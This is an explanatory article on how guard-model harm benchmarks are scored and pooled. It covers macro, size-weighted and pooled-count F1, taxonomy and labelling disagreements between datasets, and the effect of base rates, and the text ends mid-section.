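# What pooled scores across incompatible harm benchmarks actually measure

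## What is a pooled harm-benchmark score, and how is it computed?

A guard model is a classifier that reads text and labels it harmful or safe. The text is either a user's prompt to a chatbot or the chatbot's response. Companies that build products on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use guard models to stop flagged prompts from reaching the main model, flagged responses from reaching the user, or both. Developers test guard models on datasets of texts that are already labeled. Many such datasets exist, and *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) collected 40 of them. Papers and leaderboards therefore tend to combine a guard model's results on several datasets into one number, a pooled score, and rank models by it.

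Each dataset has a harm taxonomy, the list of categories that count as harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which introduced a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists nine: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright violation and, for prompts only, jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Guard models have taxonomies too, and some are much longer than others. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compares several models, including Google's ShieldGemma, which has 4 categories, and NVIDIA's Nemotron, which has 23.

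Annotators follow a label guideline, which is a set of instructions for deciding whether an example falls under the taxonomy. Two teams with the same "violence" category can have different guidelines and so label the same scene from a crime novel differently. Datasets also differ in their base rate, the share of examples labeled harmful. The base rate is about 7% in the test set of ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts, and 100% in some other datasets.

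Comparing guard models across such datasets requires a common set of labels, and the usual choice is simply harmful or safe. *AprielGuard* (2025), a report from the software company ServiceNow on its own guard model, gives the usual reason. No unified taxonomy exists, and datasets and models define their categories in incompatible ways, so comparing them category by category would be unreliable. ServiceNow therefore used the harmful-or-safe label, with a second yes-or-no label for adversarial attacks. *UniGuard* (2026) likewise maps other models' labels to safe or unsafe so that their scores are comparable. Every dataset then has the same two labels, but what counts as harmful still depends on where that dataset's annotators drew the line.

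### From counts to F1

A guard model's results on one dataset fit into four cells, because each prompt has one of two labels and gets one of two verdicts. In an invented dataset of 1,000 prompts, annotators labelled 100 harmful.

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model flags it | 80 hits (TP) | 40 false alarms (FP) |
| Guard model passes it | 20 misses (FN) | 860 correct passes (TN) |

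Recall is the share of harmful examples that the model flags, TP / (TP + FN), which comes to 80/100 = 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of safe examples that it flags, FP / (FP + TN), or 40/900 = 0.044. Precision looks at the flagged examples and asks what share of them carry the label harmful: TP / (TP + FP), or 80/120 = 0.67. Most papers on guard models report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall with harmful as the positive class:

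F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the invented dataset, F1 is 160/220 = 0.727. The harmonic mean of precision and recall is closer to the lower of the two than their ordinary mean is, so a model can't get a high F1 by flagging almost nothing, or by flagging almost everything in a mostly safe dataset.

The right-hand formula doesn't include correct passes. If the model had passed 8,600 safe prompts instead of 860, with the same 40 false alarms, its false-positive rate would fall from 4.4% to 0.5%, but its F1 would stay at 0.727. If a dataset has no safe examples, the model can't raise a false alarm, so its precision is 1 as soon as it flags anything, and F1 depends only on recall.

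### The pooling rules

Suppose we also run the same guard model on a second, smaller test of 200 prompts, 150 of them harmful. It gets 144 hits, 6 misses and 6 false alarms, so its F1 is 288/300 = 0.960. The literature has several ways to combine the two results into one number.

The macro average is the plain mean of the per-dataset scores. For K datasets,

macro average = (1/K) · Σ F1ₖ

and the invented model gets (0.727 + 0.960)/2 = 0.844. The Qwen team pools its scores this way. So do Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RePolicy*, who tested guards for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with software tools, on recordings of what the agents had done. Their "Overall" score is the mean F1 over six benchmarks, each counting for one sixth. The benchmarks range from 289 to 2,653 recordings, and the authors chose equal weights to keep the large ones from dominating the small.

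A second rule weights each dataset by its size. With nₖ examples in dataset k,

size-weighted mean = Σ nₖ · F1ₖ / Σ nₖ

The larger and harder of the two invented datasets now counts five times as much as the other, and the pooled score drops to 0.766. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of mean for PerceptGuard, a guard model for text, images, audio and video, which scores 88.98 over 24 benchmarks of user requests and 74.83 over 8 benchmarks of responses. (Papers usually multiply F1 by 100.) The paper takes its suite of benchmarks from *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). The practice of reporting such a mean goes back at least to a "weighted average" column in *GuardReasoner* (2025), which *ConsisGuard* (2026) explicitly follows. *RealGuard* (2026) also weights F1 by sample count.

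*GuardReasoner-Omni* weights benchmarks by size because they range from about 100 examples to 14,000. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues cite the same variation in size as their reason for weighting them equally. Both choices are defensible. If every example is drawn from one population of texts, a larger dataset carries more information about that population and deserves more weight. If each dataset poses a separate problem, its size reflects only how much data someone was able to label, so the datasets should count equally. Choosing between the two rules therefore assumes a view of what the datasets are samples of, and the papers do not argue for one.

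The third rule drops the per-dataset scores altogether. It adds up the hits, misses and false alarms over all datasets and computes one F1 from the totals:

pooled-count score = 2ΣTPₖ / (2ΣTPₖ + ΣFPₖ + ΣFNₖ)

The invented model has 224 hits, 46 false alarms and 26 misses in total, so its pooled-count score is 448/520 = 0.862. This is higher than either of the means, although the bigger dataset is the harder one. The pooled-count score is a weighted mean of the F1 scores, and dataset k's weight is 2TPₖ + FPₖ + FNₖ, which equals the number of examples labelled harmful plus the number the model flagged. The second dataset has few prompts but many harmful ones, so it gets the larger weight, 300 against 220. Because the weights depend on what the model flags, they differ somewhat between two guard models tested on the same data.

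Jiang, Zhang and colleagues report the pooled-count score only as a diagnostic and warn that it generally differs from their headline figure. Harsh and colleagues use pooled counts as their main measure. They merged filtered versions of four datasets into a benchmark of 79,331 examples and ranked 14 guard models by their overall recall. About 85% of the examples, including every safe one, come from RealToxicityPrompts. A small source can have almost no effect on a pooled score. StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, contributes 154 of the 43,393 harmful examples. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard model ranks first with a recall of 84%, even though it caught only 55% of the StrongREJECT prompts and the next four models caught all of them.

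For each dataset, the GuardRate leaderboard, run by HiveTrace, takes the harmonic mean of recall and the share of safe examples that a model passes. It then takes a harmonic mean over the datasets in a group (jailbreak tests, for example) and a geometric mean over the groups. Low values pull both kinds of mean down sharply, so a high score on an easy dataset can't make up for a failure on a hard one. With both invented datasets in one group, the guard model would score 0.894. Across the pooling methods in this section, the same verdicts have produced scores from 0.766 to 0.894.

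### A published table

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (October 2025) uses a macro average. One of its tables gives F1 scores for ten guard models on seven sets of English prompts. The four models below are the three competitors with the highest averages and the largest of the Qwen team's own guard models.

| Dataset | WildGuard-7B | NemoGuard-8B | PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | Qwen3Guard-8B, loose |
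|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 70.8 | 75.6 | 71.5 | 68.9 | **82.8** |
| OpenAI Moderation | 72.1 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 68.8 | **81.3** |
| Aegis | 89.4 | 81.4 | 90.3 | **91.4** | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 80.7 | 86.8 | 86.3 | **86.1** | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 98.5 | 100.0 | **99.5** | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 98.9 | 75.2 | 98.7 | **100.0** | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 81.6 | 88.1 | **88.9** | 85.6 |
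| Average | 85.8 | 82.9 | 87.0 | 90.0* | 90.0* |

Qwen3Guard can answer "controversial" as well as "safe" or "unsafe". Strict mode counts controversial cases as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. The Qwen team reports a single average for both modes, 90.0, which uses the better mode on each dataset, according to the table's note. The seven scores that went into it are in bold. The 90.0 is therefore a macro average of the better of two settings, chosen after the results were known, whereas each competitor had one setting. The team justifies having two modes on the grounds that some datasets have more permissive labels than others. But the 90.0 doesn't measure the performance available to a user who has to pick one mode in advance.

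The seven datasets have different origins. ToxicChat consists of prompts that people typed into a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna. The OpenAI Moderation set uses the taxonomy of OpenAI's moderation service, and Aegis and its larger successor Aegis 2.0 come from NVIDIA. SimpleSafetyTests is a set of 100 prompts on severe risks such as self-harm and physical violence. HarmBench contains harmful requests for testing whether language models resist attack, and WildGuardTest, from the Allen Institute for AI, mixes synthetic and human-written prompts. *AprielGuard* reports recall instead of F1 for SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, since they contain only harmful prompts. The Qwen team reports F1 for all seven datasets, so two of the scores it averages do not measure false alarms.

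Model rankings differ between datasets. ShieldGemma-9B, one of the models left out above, has the highest score of any model on OpenAI Moderation (82.1) but the second-lowest average (70.4). Switching Qwen3Guard-8B from strict to loose mode raises its ToxicChat score by 14 points and lowers its Aegis score by 15.

### Labels and judges

All the scores so far compare a guard model's verdicts with labels. Much of the evidence on harm benchmarks comes instead from testing chat models. The tester sends a chat model harmful prompts, and a judge decides how many of its answers are harmful. The judge may be a person, a general-purpose language model or a guard model. Its verdicts take the place of the labels, so its mistakes are counted as good or bad behaviour by the chat model.

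Another table in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows the size of that effect. It reports the safety of Qwen3-4B, an ordinary chat model, on 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts. A much larger Qwen model, used as a judge, rated 47.5% of the chat model's answers safe, while WildGuard rated 64.7% safe. Both figures are for the same chat model and prompts.

Jiang, Miao and colleagues score generators and guard models separately. They gave harmful requests to four generators of audio and video and measured how often the generators produced harmful clips. Three AI judges were unanimous on only 62% of the clips, so the researchers had three human experts review all 32,592, and the experts were unanimous on 96%. They scored each guard model by the share of harmful requests it flagged, whether or not a generator went on to produce anything harmful.

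### The spread of averaging, and an old objection

Pooled scores have become the usual way to rank guard models. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which the firm Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with NVIDIA, compares guard models that include several of NVIDIA's own. Its headline number is the mean F1 over WildGuardTest (1,699 prompts), ToxicChat (5,083) and XSTest (450). The three benchmarks count equally, again so that ToxicChat does not dominate, which means the 450 XSTest prompts account for a third of the headline score. To its credit, Artificial Analysis also reports recall and the share of safe prompts passed separately, and advises readers to choose a model according to which kind of error is worse for them.

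The GuardBench leaderboard, which grew out of work by Bassani and Sanchez at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ranks models by the mean of six F1 scores. Two are for English prompts and English responses, both compiled from multiple sources. The other four are for prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish, so language weighs heavily in the result. MD-Judge, an open guard model, ranks second on English responses and sixth on English prompts, but eleventh overall with an average of 74.3. The overall ranking may be what a European regulator wants to know, but it is of little use to someone with an English-only product. IBM Research publicized the ranking in *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, which announced that the company's Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places. Differences between leaders can be very small. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026),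 the new model LLaDA-Guard has the best "overall F1" at 84.91, followed by WildGuard at 84.83. HiveTrace warns that small differences on its leaderboard may be statistically insignificant, since it publishes neither sample sizes nor confidence intervals.

Twenty years ago, machine-learning researchers seldom averaged scores across datasets, and Demšar (2006) argued that they were right not to. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, he asked how to compare classifiers that have each been scored on many datasets. He reviewed five years of papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. Of the papers that compared classifiers, the share that averaged scores over datasets was 0% in 1999, 4% in 2000, 6% in 2001, 0% in 2002 and 10% in 2003.

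Demšar's main objection came from Webb, who had written in 2000 that "it is debatable whether error rates in different domains are commensurable". Scores are commensurable if their units mean the same thing, so that adding them makes sense. An error rate of 5% may be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one, so the sum of two such rates has no clear meaning. Demšar concluded that if the results are not comparable, their averages are meaningless. Mozilla.ai applies similar caution in the guard-model registry it describes in *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, where two scores are comparable only if they belong to the same cohort, which requires, among other things, the same revision of the same dataset.

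Demšar added that averages are sensitive to outliers, so one very good or very bad result can outweigh several middling ones. In the Qwen team's table, for example, NemoGuard-8B trails WildGuard-7B by 2.9 points on average, and its lower HarmBench score more than accounts for the gap. Demšar preferred tests based on ranks, which either ignore how large each difference in scores is or use only its rank.

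He also inferred that the community found averages meaningless, because so few papers reported them. By the same reasoning, the community that builds guard models must now find averages meaningful, since it reports them. But how often researchers report averages is weak evidence either way of whether averages are meaningful.

He also made an exception for averaging across datasets that pose related problems, such as medical databases on one disease from different institutions, or text-mining tasks with similar properties. The case for pooled harm scores depends on this exception. The Qwen team's seven datasets are arguably related, since they all consist of English prompts to a chatbot, to be classified as harmful or not. But the team reports that the datasets follow inconsistent safety policies, so the exception covers them only if those policies are similar enough for "harmful" to mean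 roughly the same thing in all seven. Hospitals that pool their records on a disease normally meet the equivalent condition, because they have agreed on how to diagnose it.

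## How far do the datasets disagree about what is harmful?

Different organisations wrote the harm taxonomies and label guidelines behind the seven datasets in the Qwen team's average. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) complained about the lack of a common standard in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, which describes how OpenAI built its moderation service. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the same complaint in *POLY-GUARD*.

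Researchers had this problem before guard models were common, when they merged hate-speech and toxicity datasets to train classifiers. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained the same small language model on each of six older datasets and on all six combined, then tested every version on real chatbot prompts. The combined version reached an F1 of 42.7. Training on RealToxicityPrompts alone gave 47.7, and training on ConvAbuse, a set of abusive conversations with chatbots, gave 51.6. The ConvAbuse score had a standard deviation of 8 points over five runs, but the RealToxicityPrompts score varied little. Markov and colleagues likewise found that public datasets helped at first but could hurt their classifier once they had enough examples labelled under their own taxonomy. Lin and colleagues attribute the poor results to differences in the kind of text, and Markov and colleagues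 to both the text and the taxonomy, so the two studies don't show how much conflicting definitions contributed.

### Four kinds of disagreement

The simplest disagreement is when one taxonomy has a category that another lacks. OpenAI's taxonomy has five top-level categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. BeaverTails, a dataset of questions with chatbot answers, has 14, according to *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026). They include drugs and weapons, privacy violations, and controversial topics and politics. A request for help making an illegal drug therefore fits a BeaverTails category but none of OpenAI's five.

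Translating between taxonomies loses information. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which describes a multilingual content moderator, maps the categories of several other systems onto its own. Animal abuse, child abuse and drug abuse all end up at the same level of its "misconduct" category, and one system's category for promoting extremist content has no counterpart. *BELLS-O* (2026) rejects the existing taxonomies as either too granular, with over 50 categories, or not exhaustive enough. It introduces a new one with 11 categories, which suits its own evaluation but adds another taxonomy to reconcile.

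Two taxonomies can also share a category but draw its boundary in different places. OpenAI's violence category covers threats and extremely graphic scenes but exempts neutral depictions of violence in context. The "violent" category in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* covers instructions for violence and also "depictions of violence", with no such exemption. A sober news report of a stabbing is safe under OpenAI's definition but, on a literal reading, harmful under Qwen's. OpenAI is stricter on self-harm, where its category includes any graphic description, while Qwen's lists encouragement and methods. Since neither policy is stricter in both categories, a guard model that followed Qwen's definitions literally couldn't match OpenAI's labels just by becoming more or less cautious.

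What counts as harmful also depends on the setting. Markov and colleagues point out that "I will kill you" counts as violence in their taxonomy but may be unobjectionable in a novel. Kang and colleagues note that a privacy violation means something different on social media than in a personnel department. They wrote test examples from the published policies of eight fields. LlamaGuard 4, a guard model from Meta, scored an F1 between 62 and 66 on the examples from social media policies, but only 5 on those from the EU's AI Act and 6 on those from its data protection law.

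The third kind of disagreement is over what annotators label. ToxicChat's annotators label the user's message, while BeaverTails' annotators label the question and answer together. So when a chatbot refuses a vile request, ToxicChat's annotators can correctly label the request toxic and BeaverTails' annotators can correctly label the exchange safe. Markov and colleagues drew the texts in the OpenAI Moderation set from a web crawl and from language models, although guard-model papers list it among their prompt datasets. This weakens the argument that the seven datasets are related because they all consist of prompts to a chatbot.

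Finally, annotators may be answering different questions about the same item. XSTest labels prompts by what the user intends, so a prompt about how to "kill" a computer process is safe despite the word. HarmBench labels chatbot responses by whether they contain an unambiguous instance of the harmful behaviour. *WildGuard* (2024) treats harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals as three separate tasks. In *AprielGuard*, ServiceNow used WildGuard's test examples for a further task, measuring whether guard models recognise adversarial attacks. Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 of 1 out of 100 on that task, compared with 88.9 in the Qwen team's own test of whether it could tell if the prompts were harmful.

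The table compares five widely used datasets on these points.

| Dataset | Texts | What the label applies to | What counts as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Real messages to the Vicuna demonstration | The user's message | Toxic content, with a separate label for jailbreaks |
| OpenAI Moderation | Web text and model-generated text | The text itself | Five categories, with written exemptions for neutral or educational content |
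| Aegis | Exchanges between people and language models | The prompt, in the Qwen team's and ServiceNow's tests | 13 critical and 9 "sparse" risk categories |
| BeaverTails | Questions with chatbot answers | Question and answer together | 14 categories, including controversial topics and politics |
| WildGuardTest | Synthetic and human-written prompts, with responses | Prompt, response and refusal separately | Categories such as cyberattack, defamation and sexual content |

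Ghosh, Varshney and Galinkin (2024) made the *AEGIS* taxonomy broad because they found that existing datasets left critical areas uncovered. ToxicChat's definition of toxicity comes from earlier research on offensive social media posts, which may be why its labels are comparatively permissive towards polite but risky prompts.

The datasets also differ in how annotators applied the definitions. Four of the ToxicChat researchers did the labelling themselves. To save work, they accepted about 4,700 messages as non-toxic because Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector, gave them very low scores. OpenAI used outside annotators, gave them detailed instructions, and held regular sessions to discuss borderline cases. Markov and colleagues warn that imprecise instructions force annotators to rely on their own judgement.

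### Strict and loose versions of one guard model

The Qwen team plotted precision against recall for several guard models and found that the models' policies fitted some datasets much better than others. WildGuard-7B fits Aegis well but flags too much on OpenAI Moderation. ShieldGemma-9B shows the opposite pattern, scoring highest on OpenAI Moderation but trailing WildGuard by 19 points on Aegis.

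The "controversial" verdict is the team's response to this problem. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness depends on context or is open to disagreement between applications. To find examples of it, the team relied on an earlier observation: if a model trains on a larger share of safe examples, it becomes more permissive and passes some borderline texts that it would otherwise flag. The team split its training data into two halves. On the first half it trained strict and lenient models, by varying the mix of safe and unsafe examples, and then it had both kinds label the second half. An example on which they conflicted became controversial. The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process, and afterwards used a larger Qwen model to clean up the labels. (The team writes that the strict models received the extra safe examples, which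 contradicts its own observation. The method works whichever way round it was.)

In practice, a controversial text is one near the decision boundary of models trained on the Qwen team's labels. To identify these texts, the team didn't compare OpenAI's guideline with Aegis's or ask people who hold different views. Strict and loose mode are best understood as two settings of a single policy. Switching between them can adjust for a dataset whose annotators were more or less tolerant than Qwen's, but not for a category that Qwen's policy lacks.

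To test the label's value, the team compared versions of its 4-billion-parameter guard model with and without it. These are the F1 scores on prompts:

| Dataset | Without the label | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.0 | 99.5 | 96.9 |
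| HarmBench | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| Average | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

Loose mode scores 14.7 points higher than strict mode on ToxicChat but 15.6 points lower on Aegis. ServiceNow separately tested the 8-billion-parameter version and found the same reversal, with loose mode scoring 81 to strict mode's 63 on ToxicChat and 76 to 92 on Aegis. The Qwen team concludes that ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation have much more permissive criteria than the other datasets. That is probably right, although the datasets' different base rates could produce part of the pattern.

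The last row, which the Qwen team does not print, shows that neither mode has a higher average than the model without the label. The average rises to 89.4 if we take the better mode on each dataset, as the team does for its headline results. The whole gain of 3.6 points therefore comes from matching the mode to the dataset, not from recognising harm better at a fixed setting.

On the seven response datasets in the same experiment, strict and loose scores differ by only 2.7 points on average, compared with 8.2 for prompts. The Qwen team suggests that prompt datasets follow different philosophies of risk. Under a "trust-but-verify" approach, annotators don't mark a borderline prompt harmful, because they assume the chatbot will answer it responsibly. Under a "prevent-at-source" approach, they mark it harmful even though the answer might have been harmless. Annotators have less to guess about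 with a response, since the chatbot has already answered. The team presents this as a hypothesis and doesn't test it. Another possible explanation is that Qwen3Guard gives the "controversial" verdict less often to responses, which would make the two modes differ less whatever the datasets' policies.

### Relabelling under one policy

Suleymanov and colleagues applied a single policy to samples from eight datasets. In their system, CourtGuard, language models argue for and against the safety of a chatbot's response, based on policy documents from OpenAI and MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Another model then gives a verdict. The researchers examined cases in which the verdict contradicted the original label, and reversed the label only if three human auditors all agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning.

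The audit changed 22 of 150 labels (14.67%) in the BeaverTails sample and 39 of 270 (14.44%) in the ToxicChat sample. Every model's XSTest scores were the same before and after the audit, so it seems to have left that dataset's labels unchanged.

The reversals went in both directions. HarmBench had applied the label "safe" to a realistic bomb threat written by a chatbot, and BeaverTails had applied "unsafe" to a description of foxglove as a garden plant that is toxic in large amounts.

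Suleymanov and colleagues write that a reversal does not make the original dataset wrong. The dataset may rest on different policy assumptions, its annotators may have labelled a different object, or the case may be borderline. For example, some ToxicChat conversations have no chatbot response. An empty response can't help anyone do harm, so it is safe under a policy for responses, even though the user's message was toxic as labelled. For BeaverTails, the researchers attribute most reversals to mismatched categories and to the dataset's practice of judging question and answer together. This is inconsistent with other parts of the paper, where they call the same conflicts "label noise" and describe the audited labels as corrected.

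The percentages could be too low or too high. The auditors didn't look at cases where CourtGuard and the original label agreed, so they would have missed any where both conflicted with the policy. They could also see CourtGuard's arguments when they judged the remaining cases, which may have swayed them. The samples are small, and the researchers balanced them by category, so the rates may not hold for the full datasets.

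The audit also gave CourtGuard an advantage, because a label could change only to match CourtGuard's verdict. On ToxicChat, the F1 of CourtGuard's strongest version rose from 0.58 to 0.78, while WildGuard's rose from 0.53 to 0.66.

### Skill, and agreement with the dataset's policy

A simple case shows how policy enters the score. Suppose that a guard model applies its own policy without a single mistake. Let P be the set of prompts that are harmful under its policy and Q the set that are harmful under the dataset's. The hits are the prompts in both sets, the false alarms are those only in P, and the misses are those only in Q. The formula for F1 then becomes

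F1 = 2|P ∩ Q| / (|P| + |Q|)

where the bars denote the number of prompts in a set. This measures how far the two policies overlap. If the dataset labels 100 prompts harmful and the model's policy covers 130, of which 90 are among those 100, the F1 is 180/230, or 78.3. A sloppier model that follows the dataset's policy, catching 85 of the 100 and raising 15 false alarms, gets 85.0. The second model makes more mistakes by its own standard and still ranks higher.

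CourtGuard's audit gives a rough idea of how large this effect is in real data. A guard model that reproduced the audited labels perfectly would be only 85.6% accurate against the original labels of the ToxicChat sample, and 85.3% for BeaverTails.

If agreement between policies matters this much, a guard model should do unusually well on a test set from its own developers. The Qwen team's tables can be used to check this because they include models from two teams that also published datasets. NemoGuard-8B and Aegis 2.0 come from the same NVIDIA paper, and WildGuard's developers released the model, its training data and WildGuardTest together.

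| F1 on | NemoGuard-8B | WildGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0, prompts | **86.8** | 80.7 |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 81.6 | **88.9** |
| Aegis 2.0, responses | **87.6** | 83.2 |
| WildGuardTest, responses | **77.5** | 75.4 |
| Aegis (first version), prompts | 81.4 | **89.4** |

On prompts, NemoGuard and WildGuard each beat the other on their own developers' test set, by 6.1 and 7.3 points. NemoGuard's 86.8 is the best score of any model on the Aegis 2.0 prompts, and WildGuard's 88.9 ties with Qwen3Guard-8B for the best on WildGuardTest. On responses, the advantage is much weaker. NemoGuard wins on both datasets, though by more on its own. It loses by 8 points on the first version of Aegis, even though NVIDIA made that dataset too. So the advantage seems to come more from a particular set of data and guidelines than from the company that wrote them.

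Other developers' models can partly catch up with the home model. PolyGuard-Qwen-7B scores within a point of it on both sets of prompts. WildGuard's training data is public, so any developer can learn its policy from the examples, and the close scores don't necessarily mean that PolyGuard applies a more universal definition of harm.

A home advantage may also come partly from familiar style, because developers who build a training set and a test set together tend to collect similar texts for both. Suleymanov and colleagues tested the effect of policy separately by keeping the model and the test examples fixed and changing only the policy documents. With the MLCommons policy alone, CourtGuard's accuracy on JailJudge, a set of jailbreak attempts with chatbot responses, was 84.0%. Adding OpenAI's usage policies raised it to 88.7%. On their WildGuard sample, the same change shifted accuracy by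 only about one point. Some of the gain may come from giving the model more text to reason with, but the underlying model had not improved.

### Telling policy apart from mistakes

When a guard model applies its own policy correctly but disagrees with a dataset's label, the policies may differ, the annotator may have made a mistake, or the text may be hard to classify under any policy. A pooled score counts all three cases as model errors.

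An annotator has made a mistake if the label contradicts the dataset's own guideline, which someone can check by comparing the two. The foxglove example looks like such a mistake, since no BeaverTails category obviously covers a botanical description with a warning attached. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI looked for mistakes systematically. They split their training data in half, trained a model on each half, and flagged every example in the other half where the model's prediction differed from the label. They then audited a random portion of the flagged examples, and if more than 30% of those were mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the flagged examples.

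A case is ambiguous when careful annotators follow the same guideline and still disagree about it. Annotators of BeaverTails agreed on 81.68% of safety labels. Suleymanov and colleagues had three people label responses to nine kinds of test prompt, mostly jailbreak attacks, all under the MLCommons policy. The three were unanimous on 87.7% of responses on average, but on only 64% for an attack called Puzzler, which hides the harmful request behind clues. ToxicChat reports 96% agreement in a trial, but much of that agreement could arise by chance. Only 7% of the messages in the trial were toxic, and two people who each flagged 7% of messages at random would agree about 87% of the time.

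If the disagreement comes from policy, annotators who share a guideline should agree with one another, annotators with different guidelines should not, and the conflicts should cluster where the two guidelines diverge. The direct test would be to train one group of annotators on the Aegis guideline and another on OpenAI's, then have several people in each group label the same prompts. Disagreement within a group would reflect ambiguity and mistakes, and a consistent gap between the groups would reflect policy. CourtGuard's audit covers only part of this design because the auditors applied the new policy without rechecking the labels against the old guidelines. The audit therefore doesn't show how many of the 61 reversals in BeaverTails and ToxicChat were mistakes under those guidelines.

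The Qwen team's experiment is indirect evidence that the datasets apply different policies. Random labelling errors would tend to lower the scores of both modes, and would be unlikely to favour loose mode by about 15 points on ToxicChat and strict mode by about as much on Aegis. The two datasets differ systematically, whether in their written definitions, the annotators' shared habits, or how many harmful prompts each contains.

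## What does the share of harmful examples do to a score?

The base rate affects F1 even when a guard model behaves identically on every dataset. Take a dataset of N examples with base rate p, and a guard model with recall r and false-positive rate f. Of the pN harmful examples, the model flags prN and misses p(1 − r)N. Of the (1 − p)N safe examples, it wrongly flags (1 − p)fN. Putting these counts into F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) and cancelling N gives

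F1 = 2pr / (p(1 + r) + (1 − p)f)

Dividing top and bottom by p makes the effect easier to see:

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f · (1 − p)/p)

The fraction (1 − p)/p is the number of safe examples for each harmful one. It multiplies the false-positive rate, so the same rate lowers the score more on a dataset with a larger share of safe examples.

Suppose a guard model has a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.08 on every test set. The table applies those rates to four test sets, using counts from *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that sends easy texts to a small guard model and hard ones to a large one. The last column is for a classifier that flags every example.

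| Test set | Harmful examples | Base rate | Precision | F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 362 of 5,083 | 7% | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| WildGuardTest, responses | 282 of 1,689 | 17% | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 522 of 1,680 | 31% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 754 of 1,699 | 44% | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Any all-harmful set | all | 100% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

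The same classifier's F1 ranges from 0.59 to 0.92. On ToxicChat it gets about 308 hits and 378 false alarms, so most of its flags are wrong. On the WildGuardTest prompts it gets 641 hits and only 76 false alarms.

Real guard models' error rates vary between benchmarks, but the base rate still explains much of the variation in their scores. Lee and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3-1B, a small guard model from Meta, has an F1 of 0.31 on ToxicChat and 0.75 on the WildGuardTest prompts. Their precision and recall figures imply that the model caught 55% of harmful prompts on ToxicChat and 69% on WildGuardTest, with false-positive rates of 15% and 12%. If ToxicChat had WildGuardTest's base rate and the model kept its ToxicChat error rates, its F1 would be 0.63. The base rate accounts for about 32 of the 44 points between the two scores. Lowering WildGuardTest's base rate to ToxicChat's gives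 the same split.

The base rate can also change which of two models scores higher, as *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows for F1. Suppose one guard model has a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.15, and a more cautious one has 0.80 and 0.02. At ToxicChat's base rate, the cautious model has an F1 of 0.78 and the other has 0.49. At the base rate of the WildGuardTest prompts, the cautious model has 0.88 and the other has 0.89. The paper warns that researchers could choose a base rate that favours their own classifier.

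### The score of flagging everything

A classifier that flags every example has a recall and a false positive rate of 1, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of harmful examples. An F1 of 0.6 is well above this baseline on ToxicChat but below it on the WildGuardTest prompts.

Some published F1 scores are lower than a classifier would get by flagging everything. *WildGuard* counts 233 harmful prompts among the 359 in the Aegis test set, so flagging everything scores 78.7. Qwen3Guard-8B in loose mode scored 76.0 on Aegis in the Qwen team's table, and *RealGuard* reports 71.9 for Llama Guard 3-8B and 68.0 for Llama Guard 4. This comparison assumes that all three scores are for the same 359 prompts. These models are still far more useful than a classifier that flags everything, which would block every user. But when most examples are harmful, F1 penalises missed harm much more than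 false alarms.

Flagging every example also sets a high baseline for averages. On six of the Qwen team's seven datasets, leaving out Aegis 2.0, it gets a macro average of about 67. *RealGuard* reports an average of 77 for Llama Guard 4 on the same six, only ten points higher.

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) found this problem in their own results. They trained a Polish guard model with five harm categories and compared it with an existing one, Bielik Guard, on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 prompts, 505 of which are about crime. After they tuned both models' thresholds on the same data, their model had an F1 of 0.929 and Bielik Guard 0.903, with counts pooled over the categories. A classifier that always answered "crime" would have scored 0.910. Their model's lead was statistically significant, but they wrote that the level of the scores is not evidence of competence. If the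 five categories' F1 scores are averaged equally instead, always answering "crime" scores only 0.197.

### Datasets with no safe examples

When every example is harmful, p = 1 and the false-positive rate drops out of the formula:

F1 = 2r / (1 + r)

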